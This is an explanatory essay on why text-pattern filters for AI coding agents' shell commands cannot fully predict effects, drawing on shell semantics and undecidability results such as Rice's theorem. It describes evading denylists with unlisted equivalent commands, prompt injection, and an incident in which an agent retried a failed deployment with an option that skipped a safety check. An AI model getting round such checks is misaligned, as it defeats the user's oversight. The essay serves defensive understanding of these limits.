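# Why matching the text of a shell command cannot fully classify what it does

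## What a command filter reads and what the shell then does

A command filter reads a shell command before it runs and allows it, refuses it or passes it on for review. The shell is the program behind a computer's text window. It takes a line such as `ls notes`, works out which program the line names, and starts that program. Both people and AI agents write such commands. An AI agent is a language model inside a software loop that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results, so the model can work through a task in many steps. To fix a bug, an agent may search a folder, run the project's tests, install a library and delete a temporary file, all through a single tool that accepts any shell command.

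One bad command can erase a folder or publish a password, so the makers of these agents put filters in front of the shell. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code all compare proposed commands with patterns that users can write. A pattern describes a syntactic property, which is a fact about the command's text, such as beginning with `git push`. The user cares about the command's effect, which is what running it changes or reveals. How well the text predicts the effect depends largely on what the shell does with the text after the filter has decided.

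### The three-way check

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, describe an arrangement they found in several agents. The filter refuses commands that match a pattern on a denylist and lets commands that match a pattern on an allowlist run without review. Everything else goes to a reviewer, either the user or a model judge, which is a language model that decides whether the command should run.

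The products differ in how they resolve conflicts between rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a user cannot make a narrow exception to a broad deny rule. In OpenCode, according to its *Permissions*, the last matching rule wins, so exceptions go below the broad rule. OpenCode asks the user about a command that matches no rule, but its default policy begins with a rule that allows everything. Codex applies the strictest of all the matching rules. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that these rules decide which commands may run outside the sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits what a running command can reach. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that in Visual Studio Code a rule with the value `false` sends the command to the user for approval and does not block it.

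In August 2026, Anthropic made a model, rather than the user, the default reviewer for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This high rate does not prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern safe commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do push back when a prompt gives them something to think about. Chen and Lin, working from an earlier figure of 93%, conclude that human review has largely become a second allowlist and that the denylist now provides most of the protection.

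### How a pattern matches

Exact matching is the simplest method. A Claude Code rule with no asterisk in it matches one command, character for character.

Prefix matching compares only the beginning of a command. Codex treats a command as a list of arguments and checks whether the list starts with the words in the rule. A rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, matches `gh pr view 7888` but not `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because `--repo openai/codex` comes between `pr` and `view`. OpenAI includes both examples in its documentation to warn people who write rules.

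Wildcard matching lets a symbol stand for text that varies. An asterisk usually matches any run of characters, including none, and in OpenCode a question mark matches exactly one character. A space can change which programs a rule covers. In Claude Code, the rule `ls *` covers the program `ls` and its arguments, while `ls*` also covers `lsof`, a different program.

Regular expressions are a more powerful notation for describing strings, with symbols for alternatives, repetition, and the start and end of a line. Microsoft's example, `/^git (status|show\b.*)$/`, approves `git status` on its own and any command that starts with `git show`.

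Chen and Lin's definition covers all of these. A deny rule is a function *r* that takes a command *c* and its arguments *a* and returns true or false, and a denylist blocks the command if *r*(*c*, *a*) is true for at least one rule on the list. The definition doesn't specify how a rule is evaluated. A regular expression can draw finer distinctions than a prefix can, but both match only the text of the command, and its effect is determined only when it runs.

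Most filters process the text before matching it. Claude Code splits a chain such as `npm test && git status` into its two commands, so that permission for one does not cover the other. It also strips a fixed set of wrappers such as `time`, which runs another program and reports how long it took. This is a modest form of canonicalisation, the rewriting of different spellings into one standard form.

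### One command on its way through the shell

The command `grep -c "$WORD" *.md > counts.txt` counts the lines that contain a certain word in each of a folder's `.md` files and saves the counts. Suppose that the variable `WORD` holds `milk` and that the folder contains two such files, `april.md` and `may.md`. The filter decides based on the command's text as written, before the shell starts processing it. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), the standard that defines the common shell, specifies the order of the shell's steps, and GNU's *Shell Operation* summarizes the same sequence for Bash, the most familiar shell on Linux.

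| Stage | What happens | The command at that point |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter decides** | The shell has not started | `grep -c "$WORD" *.md > counts.txt` |
| Splitting | The shell cuts the line into words and operators | `grep`, `-c`, `"$WORD"`, `*.md`, `>`, `counts.txt` |
| Parsing | It recognises one simple command with a redirection | The same pieces, now with roles |
| Expansion | It inserts the variable's value and replaces the wildcard with file names | `grep -c "milk" april.md may.md`, output to `counts.txt` |
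| Quote removal | It deletes the quotation marks | `grep -c milk april.md may.md`, output to `counts.txt` |
| Redirection | It opens `counts.txt`, creating or emptying it, and drops that part from the arguments | `grep`, `-c`, `milk`, `april.md`, `may.md` |
| Finding the program | It looks for something named `grep` | A particular file, such as `/usr/bin/grep` |
| Running | It starts the program and usually waits for it to finish | Two counts in `counts.txt` |

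The text the filter read lacked several facts that determine the command's result. It contained `$WORD` and `*.md`, but not the value `milk` or the names of the two matching files. It also did not show which program `grep` would run. For a name without a slash, the shell first checks its built-in commands and any functions the user has defined, then searches the directories listed in the `PATH` variable.

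During expansion, the shell first replaces variables, nested commands and arithmetic with their values, then splits the results at spaces, and then matches wildcards against the files on disk. Quotation marks keep a value from being split. If `WORD` held `oat milk` and the user had left them out, `grep` would have searched for `oat` and treated `milk` as a file name.

Nested commands are a harder problem for a filter that checks the finished text instead of the original. In `echo "Today is $(date)"`, the shell runs `date` during expansion and puts its output into the line, so the finished text does not exist until part of the command has run. An earlier line can also set the variables, create the files or define the functions that a later line depends on, because The Open Group requires the shell to execute each complete command before it splits the next one into words.

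Products handle this boundary differently. Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it consists of plain words and simple connecting operators. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection or a nested command, Codex applies its rules to the whole script as a single unit. Claude Code tries to interpret more, and asks for approval when it cannot fully parse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters. It also asks in some cases when a wildcard is used with a program that can write files, because the names that replace the wildcard could change what the program does. OpenCode matches shell rules against the raw text and does not expand the abbreviation for the user's home folder. Visual Studio Code reads zsh and fish commands with a grammar made for Bash, even though the languages differ, and Microsoft acknowledges this limitation.

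A filter can also use information about the environment in which a command will run. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that returns ALLOW, WARN or DENY. Besides the command, it receives the locations of the project folder and the user's home folder, and enough information about the file system to follow links from one file name to another. This lets it determine where some paths lead. It does not receive the user's request or the conversation, and the paper presents it as a complement to a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

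### Two small examples

The command `cat notes.txt` prints the file `notes.txt`, while `head notes.txt` prints its first ten lines, the default that The Open Group (2024) illustrates in its entry for the program. The Open Group's *head*, an earlier edition of the same entry, specifies that a file shorter than the limit is printed whole. On a short file, the two commands therefore print the same text, and a denylist that includes `cat` but not `head` does not keep the file private. Here `head` is an unlisted equivalent, a command that has an effect the denylist is meant to prevent but matches none of its patterns.

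Adding `head` to the list closes that gap, but it is hard to know when the list is complete, because a normal computer has many programs that can read a file and new software adds more. Chen and Lin reproduce a denylist from a public project that includes `cat`, `head` and four other programs but still misses some, as did most of the 1,709 denylists they tested. An allowlist with the same omission does less harm, because leaving out `head` only means that the user has to answer one more question.

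The other example is `make test`. Make is a tool for building and checking software, and it takes its instructions from a project file called the makefile. GNU's *What a Rule Looks Like* explains that a rule in that file pairs a target, which can be the name of an action such as `test`, with a recipe of one or more commands. GNU's chapter on execution adds that Make runs each line of the recipe in a new shell. The filter therefore reads only the words `make test`, not the commands in the makefile that the shells run.

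Suppose a Makefile's recipe for `test` is the single line `echo ok`, which prints a word. If a colleague replaces that line with one that runs three hundred tests and writes a report to disk, the command `make test` has a different effect even though its text hasn't changed. Changes like this are a normal part of a coding agent's work, because its job is to edit a project's files.

Let *f*(*t*) be the filter's verdict on a text *t*, and let *E*(*t*, *s*) be the effect of running *t* when the computer is in state *s*, which includes every file on it. A longer list can give `cat` and `head` the same verdict when they have the same effect in a given state, but it cannot fix the problem with `make test`, because *E*(`make test`, *s*₁) can be acceptable while *E*(`make test`, *s*₂) is not. Since *f* depends only on *t*, it returns the same verdict in both states and is wrong in one of them. This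 is true whether the filter is a regular expression, the best available language model or a careful human expert, as long as it sees only the words `make test`.

A filter can open the makefile, and a reviewer with access to the project often should, but the filter is then no longer judging the command by its text. It has to follow the recipe to the programs that the recipe starts, and then to whatever files those programs load. The files must also stay unchanged between the check and the run, which Liu and colleagues leave to other protections and do not promise for CARE.

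The allowlist is most affected by this second example. Anthropic illustrates its permission prompt with `npm test`, which serves the same purpose in JavaScript projects, and one option on the prompt is to stop asking about commands of that form. A user who picks that option approves the command's name and anything the project may later make it run.

### Programs inside commands

A command can also contain a complete program. `python3 -c 'print(2 + 2)'` starts Python and gives it a one-line program to run. Python, like the shell, is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs given to it as text. The shell treats everything between the single quotation marks as one word and passes it to Python unchanged. That word is written in Python, so a filter cannot interpret it using the rules of shell grammar.

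If a command contains a self-contained Python program, its text determines what will happen, which isn't true of `make test`. But the filter has no dependable way to work out what that is. Python is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation a computer program can perform, given enough time and memory, and logicians have proved that no procedure can correctly predict the behaviour of every such program. Missing text and unpredictable behaviour often occur together, since a command like `python3 report.py` names a program whose text is in a file.

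Pattern rules that block every interpreter would stop a coding agent from doing much of its job, but allowing even one interpreter amounts to allowing nearly everything. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python with much the same effect. Auto mode, a setting in which a model does the reviewing, suspends these broad rules while it is on. That requires a list of interpreters, and some programs that people think of as simple text tools have Turing-complete languages of their own, as Chen and Lin point out. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic acknowledges of its own list that "any list will inevitably be incomplete."

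File rules have the same limit. A Claude Code user can forbid the agent to read a certain file. The rule covers the agent's own file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files, but not a Python script that opens the file. Anthropic refers users to the sandbox to block that kind of access.

### Accidents, adversaries and errors

How much this matters depends on why an agent issues a dangerous command. Anthropic distinguishes four causes. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted, or it may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is disposable. Someone may also have planted instructions in a file or web page that take control of the agent, an attack called prompt injection. Finally, the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this last cause in practice.

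A command that results from overeagerness or an honest mistake wasn't chosen to get past the filter, so it will usually have its ordinary form, and a rule written for that form will usually catch it. Anthropic recommends its deny rules on roughly this basis, saying that a rule covers the form that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

Prompt injection and misalignment introduce an adversary, so a command filter's worst case matters more than its average case. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who can dictate the agent's commands and has read the denylist. The second assumption is plausible because projects often store the list in the same public repository as their code. Such an attacker needs only one unlisted command that does the same thing as a blocked one. Microsoft accordingly calls automatic approval of terminal commands in its own product "a best-effort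 convenience, not a security boundary".

The two cases can overlap. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent whose deployment command failed a safety check and which then retried with an option that skipped the check. There was no attacker, only an agent trying to finish its task, but its second attempt was no longer a random sample of the commands that agents usually write. Because a refusal can lead an agent to look for another route, auto mode tells the agent not to work around a block and returns control to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

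A filter can err by letting a dangerous command through (a false negative) or by stopping a harmless one (a false positive). Its detection rate is the share of dangerous commands it stops, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless commands it stops. Neither rate means much alone, because a filter can detect 100% of dangerous commands by refusing everything, or have no false positives by allowing everything. A filter that classified every command correctly would have a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero.

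What counts as stopping a command also matters. Asking the user is less disruptive than refusing the command, but it protects only if the user reads the question. Liu and colleagues count a warning as a block when they score the version of CARE that has no model judge.

Because dangerous commands are rare, even a low false-positive rate can leave the reviewer with mostly false alarms. If an agent issues 10,000 harmless commands and 10 dangerous ones, a filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate stops 9 dangerous commands and 100 harmless ones. If each stop becomes a prompt, about eleven in twelve prompts concern a harmless command, so a user who learns to click "yes" is usually right to do so.

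The detection rate also depends as much on the dangerous commands used in the test as on the filter. If the 90% was measured on accidents, it is little evidence of how well the filter would stop an attacker who has read the rules and can use only commands it misses.

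## What has been proved about judging programs from their text

Once a filter allows an interpreter, or the shell's own loops and variables, judging a command means judging a program. Logicians worked out the limits of that task decades before the first AI agents. The limits apply to every automatic checker, including language models, because a language model is also a program.

### The halting problem

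The halting problem is to decide from a program's text whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in all cases. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a program called HALTS could take any program's text and always return the right answer. A programmer could then write a second program that runs HALTS on its own text. If HALTS returns "stops", the second program loops forever, and if HALTS returns "runs forever", the second program stops. Either answer is wrong, so HALTS cannot exist.

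Simulation doesn't get around this. A checker can run the program and wait, but if it gives up after a million steps, it will misjudge a program that stops at step 1,000,001, and any larger limit has the same problem. The difficulty arises even in languages much simpler than Python or the shell. Evans describes a general-purpose computer with three instructions, which add 1 to a stored number, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line if it is zero.

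### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that the same obstacle blocks almost every question about what a program computes. Rice considered programs that list whole numbers. A set of non-negative whole numbers is recursively enumerable if some program lists exactly its members, in any order and perhaps without ever finishing. Number all programs, write *W*ₙ for the set that program *n* lists, and let *C* be any collection of recursively enumerable sets. In this notation, Rice's theorem is:

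> If *C* contains some but not all recursively enumerable sets, no program can decide correctly for every *n* whether *W*ₙ is in *C*.

For example, *C* could be the collection of all sets that contain the number 7. No program can then always determine from another program's text whether 7 will ever appear on that program's list. *Rice's theorem*, a set of University of Bristol course notes, gives the usual modern version, which is about functions instead of sets. Unless a collection of computable functions is empty or contains all of them, no procedure can decide from source code whether a program computes a function in that collection.

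Rice's proof relies on the fact that a procedure can check only finitely many members of a set in a finite time. If *C* were decidable, one procedure could confirm that a set is in *C*, and another could confirm that a set is outside it. Rice showed that any non-empty collection whose members a procedure can confirm must contain some finite set and every recursively enumerable set that includes that finite set. The set of all non-negative whole numbers includes every other set, so it would have to be both in *C* and outside it.

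The theorem does not apply to syntactic properties, such as how long a program is or whether its text contains `rm`, the command that deletes files. A filter can check these easily. The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Rice noted that "special methods for particular functions" will exist, and a person may well be able to prove what one given program does.

Banning endless loops alone doesn't remove the problem. Rice extended the result to programs that return a value for every input, and even to the primitive recursive functions, which roughly correspond to programs whose loops all have a limit fixed before they start. A checker can run such a program to find out what it does with one known input, but what it does across all inputs is still undecidable in general, because there are infinitely many inputs.

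### From functions to deleted files

Rice's theorem is about the values that functions return, so it doesn't strictly cover deleting a file. A direct argument does cover it, and is almost the same as the one Evans gives for viruses. Suppose a checker *D* takes the text of any program and always correctly determines whether running that program would ever delete a certain file *F*.

1. Take any program *q*, with its input written into its text. The aim is to find out whether *q* stops.
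2. Change *q* so that it touches no real files. Wherever *q* would open, alter or delete a file, the changed version *q*′ works on a temporary copy. It stops exactly when *q* would.
3. Write a new program *p* that consists of "run *q*′, then delete *F*". Producing this text is mechanical and requires no knowledge of whether *q* stops.
4. Give the text of *p* to *D*, without running it. If *q* stops, *p* reaches its second instruction and deletes *F*, so *D* returns "yes". If *q* runs forever, *p* never reaches that instruction, and *q*′ cannot delete *F* on its own, so *D* returns "no".
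5. The answer about *p* is therefore also the answer to whether *q* stops. Since this works for every *q*, *D* would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so *D* cannot exist.

Without the second step, *q* might delete *F* and then loop forever, in which case *D* would correctly return "yes" about *p* even though *q* never stops. Evans prevents this by redirecting file writes to a "shadow" file system. The formula in the essay mistakenly reverses the detector's answer, but the explanation beside it is correct.

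Even a few lines of code can be very hard to judge. Suppose a program *q* searches for positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, such that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ, and stops only if it finds some. The program "run *q*, then delete *F*" never deletes *F*, because no such numbers exist and *q* runs forever. Pierre de Fermat asserted around 1637 that there are no such numbers, and Andrew Wiles's proof appeared in 1995. Before then, a checker could have guessed that the program never deletes *F*, but nobody could have proved it.

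The same argument applies to printing a password, sending a message or any other effect that some programs have and others don't. It holds however *D* works.

A checker that always answers must be wrong about infinitely many programs, so no finite list of corrections can make it perfect. If it were wrong about only fifty, its maker could add a table of the fifty right answers and have a perfect checker, which cannot exist. The theorem doesn't show how many of those programs anyone would ever write, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

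### Viruses without an error-free detector

Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) applied this kind of reasoning to programs that infect other programs, and *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, reproduces the argument. Suppose a detector can always recognise a virus from its appearance. Cohen imagines a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless. The detector is wrong either way, because the program spreads if classified as harmless and infects nothing if classified as a virus.

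In 1991, Franz Steinparz pointed out that Cohen's argument fails if the detector is itself a virus, because a program that runs it could then count as a virus after all. This exception is of little use to anyone who wants a detector, and Cohen had already published a more formal proof in 1989 that derives the result from the halting problem.

Cohen's result shows that no detector can recognise every virus. David Chess and Steve White proved in 2000 that for some viruses, analysts cannot even write a detector for that one virus, despite having a copy of it.

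Their example, as Selçuk and colleagues explain it, is a virus that rewrites parts of itself as it spreads and so exists in many variants. One of the parts that can change is a subroutine, and each variant spreads only if its subroutine returns "false" when applied to the variant itself. For any proposed detector *C*, some variant has *C* as its subroutine. If *C* flags that variant, the variant doesn't spread and *C* has raised a false alarm. If *C* passes it, the variant spreads and *C* has missed a virus.

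This is stronger than Cohen's result. Cohen builds his program to defeat a particular detector, so a different detector might judge it correctly. Chess and White fix the virus first, and every detector anyone writes afterwards misjudges some variant of it. The proof holds even under a looser standard that lets the detector give either answer about programs infected with other viruses. It shows that such viruses can exist, but it does not show how common they are.

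Selçuk and colleagues list other proofs that use the halting problem. These show that no general procedure can decide whether a program matches a template of malicious behaviour, or whether it contains behaviour that waits for a trigger such as a date. The trigger condition can be any computation, so deciding whether it will ever be met is as hard as deciding whether a program stops.

### What a checker can still do

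These theorems rule out a checker that takes any program as input, always gives a definite answer and is never wrong. A checker that drops one of these requirements can still be useful.

A checker can make errors in one direction only. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a rule that programs must eventually stop. No checker can enforce exactly that rule in advance, but a checker can accept only programs that stop within 100 steps. Every program it accepts will stop, but it will also reject programs that take longer to stop. A checker for deletions could likewise accept only programs with no instruction that could delete a file or start other code. It would reject a harmless program whose delete instruction is on a branch that never runs.

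This guarantee can be worthless, because a checker that refuses everything also provides it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) makes the same point about mechanisms that stop programs as they run. Enforcing a stricter policy than the intended one lets no violations through, but it can forbid acceptable runs, and the strictest policy forbids all of them. People can work with a cautious checker only if its false-positive rate is low enough.

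Another kind of checker refuses a program only when it has proof of harm, so its only errors are allowing harmful programs. It can get this proof by simulating the program on more and more inputs, for more and more steps, until a run deletes *F*. If the program can delete *F*, the search will eventually find a run that does. If it can't, the search may never end, because no finite number of finite runs shows that a deletion will never happen.

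A denylist of text patterns usually has neither guarantee. It lets through equivalent commands that are not on the list, and it may block harmless commands that match a pattern. For example, a pattern that matches `rm` anywhere in a command also matches `echo rm`, which only prints those two letters.

A checker can also be allowed to answer "unknown". Selçuk and colleagues report that Mihai Christodorescu and colleagues built a malware detector that compares programs with templates and returns either "yes" or "don't know". Command filters that send doubtful cases to a reviewer use the same idea. If all of a checker's definite answers are correct, it must answer "unknown" for infinitely many programs. Otherwise its maker could supply the missing answers in a finite table, like the table of fifty corrections, and have a complete checker, which the theorem rules out. The same theorem applies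 to a model judge that receives the leftover cases, so it too must sometimes be wrong or undecided.

A checker can give exact answers if it accepts only programs in a restricted language. In Evans's three-instruction language, a program without backward jumps executes each line at most once, so it always finishes, and a checker can follow every path through it. Codex applies this kind of restriction when it splits only certain scripts into commands. The restriction makes the splitting reliable, but it doesn't determine what the commands do, because one of them may be `make` or `python3`.

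Some questions have exact answers for unrestricted programs too. Hamlen and colleagues give the examples "stops within 100 steps" and "writes no output within the first 20 steps". A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, so a checker can in principle settle the first question by trying every possible input of that length. Even with only two possible symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such inputs, or about 10³⁰, and trying them all would take far too long.

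A checker can also require the supplier of a program to attach a formal proof that the program obeys the policy, a scheme called proof-carrying code. The checker then only has to verify the proof. Hamlen and colleagues point out that some policies that are undecidable for code alone become decidable for code paired with a proof. Someone still has to find the proof, although Schneider notes that a compiler can produce it automatically for certain policies. Like any cautious checker, this one rejects some harmless programs, in this case those that arrive without a proof.

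### The objection that real computers are finite

Turing's proof assumes a machine with unlimited memory, which no real computer has, so it doesn't directly apply to real computers. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of configurations, where a configuration is the full contents of memory plus the current place in the program. If a program running without outside input returns to an earlier configuration, it will repeat the same steps forever. A checker could therefore determine whether such a program halts by simulating it for as many steps as there are configurations. A program still running after that many steps must have repeated a configuration, so it will never stop.

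*Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (Bueno, Compton and colleagues, 2013) works out how finite limits affect the question of whether a program "unpacks", which matters to malware analysts. A program unpacks when it decompresses or decrypts code that it carries as data and then runs that code. Under the paper's formal definition, a program unpacks if it ever executes anything outside its original instructions or overwrites those instructions.

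If programs have unlimited memory, detecting whether they unpack is undecidable, and the proof follows the same plan as "run *q*, then delete *F*". Bueno and colleagues describe an interpreter that simulates any program *P* without unpacking. They change it so that it jumps to an address outside its own instructions when *P* stops. The modified interpreter unpacks exactly when *P* stops, so a perfect detector of unpacking would solve the halting problem.

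The question becomes decidable when memory is limited. The detector tries every input up to a chosen size and simulates the program on each one until it unpacks, stops or has run for more steps than there are configurations. A correct procedure therefore exists for real computers, because their memory is finite, but nobody could use it. Bueno and colleagues concede that it would take many orders of magnitude longer than the lifetime of the universe on a real computer. Even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits.

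A limit on time gives a more useful result. Bueno and colleagues proved that deciding whether there is any input on which program *P* unpacks within *t* steps is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all, and nobody has found one. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and Bueno and colleagues count *t* itself, not its number of digits, as part of that size.

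One half of the proof is easy, because the detector can check a proposed input by running *P* on it for *t* steps. For the other half, Bueno and colleagues use satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for some choice of true and false values for its variables. They construct a program that reads a choice of values, tests the formula and unpacks if the formula is true. A fast way to tell whether any input makes this program unpack would therefore be a fast way to solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete.

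The difficulty in this construction comes from the unknown input. If the detector has both the input and the time limit, it can run the program for *t* steps and check what happens. For a shell command, the input includes the contents of files, the values of variables and whatever arrives over the network. Much of that is the state *s* that a filter usually doesn't have. A time limit therefore helps a filter most when it can also try the command in a copy of the environment.

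Bueno and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't treat an NP-complete problem as hopeless, and point to the history of hardware verification. Engineers use programs called model checkers to search the possible states of a circuit for one that breaks a rule. In the early 1980s these programs could handle circuits with about 16 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. Better ways to represent sets of states raised the number to about 66, and later methods reached several hundred and then about 5,000. Some of the gains came from giving up completeness, as in one method that found errors that appear within a few steps but could miss those that take longer.

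In the same paper, Bueno and colleagues imagine an antivirus product that analyses a download for a minute or two and then guarantees that it will not unpack for six months. They admit that this seems far from reality. A program could also wait out the six months and then unpack. Their definition of unpacking excludes an interpreter that merely carries out a script's instructions, so the guarantee would not reveal what `python3 report.py` does. They also leave out malware that hides its behaviour behind its own interpreter, because they found no crisp definition of that technique.

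In *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* (2003), Spinellis considered how hard it is to identify a known virus of limited length in a known environment. If the virus's text never changes, the task is easy, because finding a fixed pattern of length *M* in a program of length *N* takes at most *N* + *M* steps. The task becomes NP-complete when the virus can change its text from copy to copy.

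The proof again uses satisfiability. Spinellis describes a virus that carries a logical formula, a counter and a record of whether any choice of values tried so far has made the formula true. Each new copy tries the next of the 2ᴺ possible choices for *N* variables and updates the record. Deciding whether the original virus could produce a final copy whose record is "true" therefore means deciding whether the formula is satisfiable.

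Spinellis then shows that accepting a few errors can make detection much faster. A detector could flag every program with this general structure, whatever its counter and record contain. It would run in linear time, meaning that its running time grows in proportion to the length of the text, but it would sometimes flag a program that could not have descended from the original virus. Spinellis thinks users would probably accept these false positives, because harmless programs rarely look like a known virus. The approach suits shell commands less well, because users often want to delete a file or contact a server.

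### Checking before, checking during and rewriting

A rule about programs can be enforced while they run as well as before. Hamlen and colleagues compare static analysis with execution monitoring, which watches a running program and steps in when it is about to break the rule, and with program rewriting, which alters the program before it runs. They define a policy broadly, as anything that divides all programs into those that satisfy it and those that do not.

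Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable policies, because enforcing a policy statically means having a procedure that always finishes, accepts every program that satisfies the policy and rejects every other program. This definition is broad enough to include standard virus scanners, as well as checkers that simulate a program, as long as they always finish. Static analysis cannot enforce the rule that a program must never write to the first 512 cells of a disk, where the boot sector is stored, because deciding whether an arbitrary program obeys it is equivalent to solving the halting problem.

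A monitor can easily enforce the boot-sector rule by stopping the program just before it writes to one of those cells. This doesn't require predicting what the program will do later.

Schneider had earlier shown that a monitor that sees only a program's steps can enforce only safety properties, which forbid some "bad thing" from happening during a run. Whether a run violates such a policy must depend on that run alone, and any violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps and impossible to repair later. "Send no messages after reading a file" meets these conditions. A ban on information leaks does not, because whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been with a different secret. A rule that nobody may be denied a resource forever also fails, because at any given moment access might still come later.

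A monitor can't enforce some safety properties either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Stopping the program doesn't stop time from passing, so the wait can still exceed the limit.

Hamlen and colleagues describe exactly which policies monitors can enforce. The policy must be co-recursively enumerable, which means that some procedure eventually rejects every program that violates it but may run forever on a program that complies. The policy must also be enforceable by rewriting programs, which rules out cases where a monitor detects a violation too late to prevent it.

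For example, a program may signal that it has finished with a resource, and a service that cannot take the resource back may then give it to another program. If the first program later uses the resource, the monitor detects that the signal was false, but by then both programs have access. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine, at the time of the signal, whether the program would use the resource later, which is again the halting problem.

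To enforce a policy, a rewriter must always finish and must output a program that satisfies the policy, whatever program it receives. If the original program already satisfied the policy, the output must also be equivalent to it. The set of policies that rewriting can enforce depends on how equivalence is defined, but it includes every policy that static analysis can enforce, except the one that no program satisfies.

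Rewriting a program can also enforce some policies that neither static analysis nor a monitor can. Suppose an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file did not exist. Deciding whether the program already complies would require comparing its behaviour with and without the file, possibly forever. A rewriter can avoid that decision by changing the program so that whenever it requests a list of the files in that folder, the secret file is left out. The program can then no longer react to the file, and its behaviour is unchanged if it already complied.

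If two programs count as equivalent when they stop on the same inputs, no rewriter can enforce the policy that a program must stop on at least one input. Hamlen and colleagues prove this by showing that such a rewriter could be used to decide an undecidable question.

### Missing information and missing computing power

Hamlen and colleagues also separate two often confused reasons why a mechanism may fail to enforce a policy. It may be unable to observe the relevant events, in which case no other mechanism with the same view can enforce the policy either. Or it may have the necessary information but lack the computational power to use it, in which case a different mechanism might succeed.

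The text of `make test` doesn't contain enough information to classify the command, because the judge also needs the makefile. A self-contained program after `python3 -c` is fully visible in the command, but judging it takes computing power. A better analyser or a longer simulation can judge more such programs correctly, though never all of them. A judge that has the makefile faces the same limit, because the makefile is itself code that it has to analyse.

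Hamlen and colleagues use a definition under which a program satisfies a rule against some event only if no possible input leads to that event. If a filter that cannot see the makefile applied this standard, it would have to refuse `make test` under any rule against deleting *F*, since some makefile has a recipe that deletes *F*. The same is true of most commands that start a project's own code. A filter that allows such commands relies on an assumption about the project. Spinellis recounts an extreme example of this dependence on context from Cohen's 1989 paper, in which Cohen proved that any finite sequence of symbols is a virus on some machine.

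Much of a monitor's advantage comes from better information. When a program is about to delete a file, the shell has already expanded the wildcards and Make has already read the makefile, so the monitor only needs to recognise the next event.

But someone still has to specify which events count. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". This resembles the problem of unlisted equivalents, but the list can be much shorter if every route passes through a few operations. For example, programs ask the operating system to open files, so a sandbox can check those requests.

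Unlike a check in advance, monitoring usually slows the program down, and it may discover a violation only after the program has done part of its work. Hamlen and colleagues note that recovery may then require undoing a partly completed computation. If a script renames forty files and then tries to delete a protected one, a monitor can block the deletion, but the forty renamed files keep their new names unless something changes them back. A filter that recognised the deletion in the script's text would have stopped the script before it renamed any files.

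## How far analysis of shell scripts has got

The theorems show that every checker fails on some programs, but not how often it would fail on the commands that people and agents write. The best evidence about that comes from researchers who look for bugs in shell scripts using static analysis, which means drawing conclusions about a program from its text without running it. Their tools do much more than the pattern rules in a command filter. Their task is also easier than a filter's in one respect, because people who write scripts usually aren't trying to hide anything.

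### Why the shell is harder to analyse than most languages

The shell mixes code and data far more often than most programming languages do. `$EDITOR notes.txt` opens a file in the user's preferred editor, but the editor's name is in the variable `EDITOR`, not in the command. The built-in command `eval` joins its arguments into a line of text and runs it as a new command, so the text of that command may not exist until the script is running.

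Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, identify two features that make the shell unusual. (POSIX is the family of standards that includes The Open Group's definition of the shell.) First, expansion can run commands while the shell is still working out what the command is. Second, the shell's basic operations are themselves requests to the operating system, such as starting a program or opening a file, which most languages leave to libraries. An exact account of the shell therefore has to include much of the operating system as well.

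The shell also leaves most of the work to other programs. It finds a program by name and passes it a list of strings, which the program interprets. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulties this creates. The strings have no types, so nothing in the shell language marks one argument as a number and another as a file name. Each program checks its own arguments, and programs share no standard signal for invalid ones. A program with ten on-off options has 1,024 possible combinations of them. The result also depends on what is on the disk. For example, `rm` deletes a file but does not delete a folder unless the user adds an option. Many programs also come without source code, and their makers can write them in any language.

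### Nested text and what a parser adds

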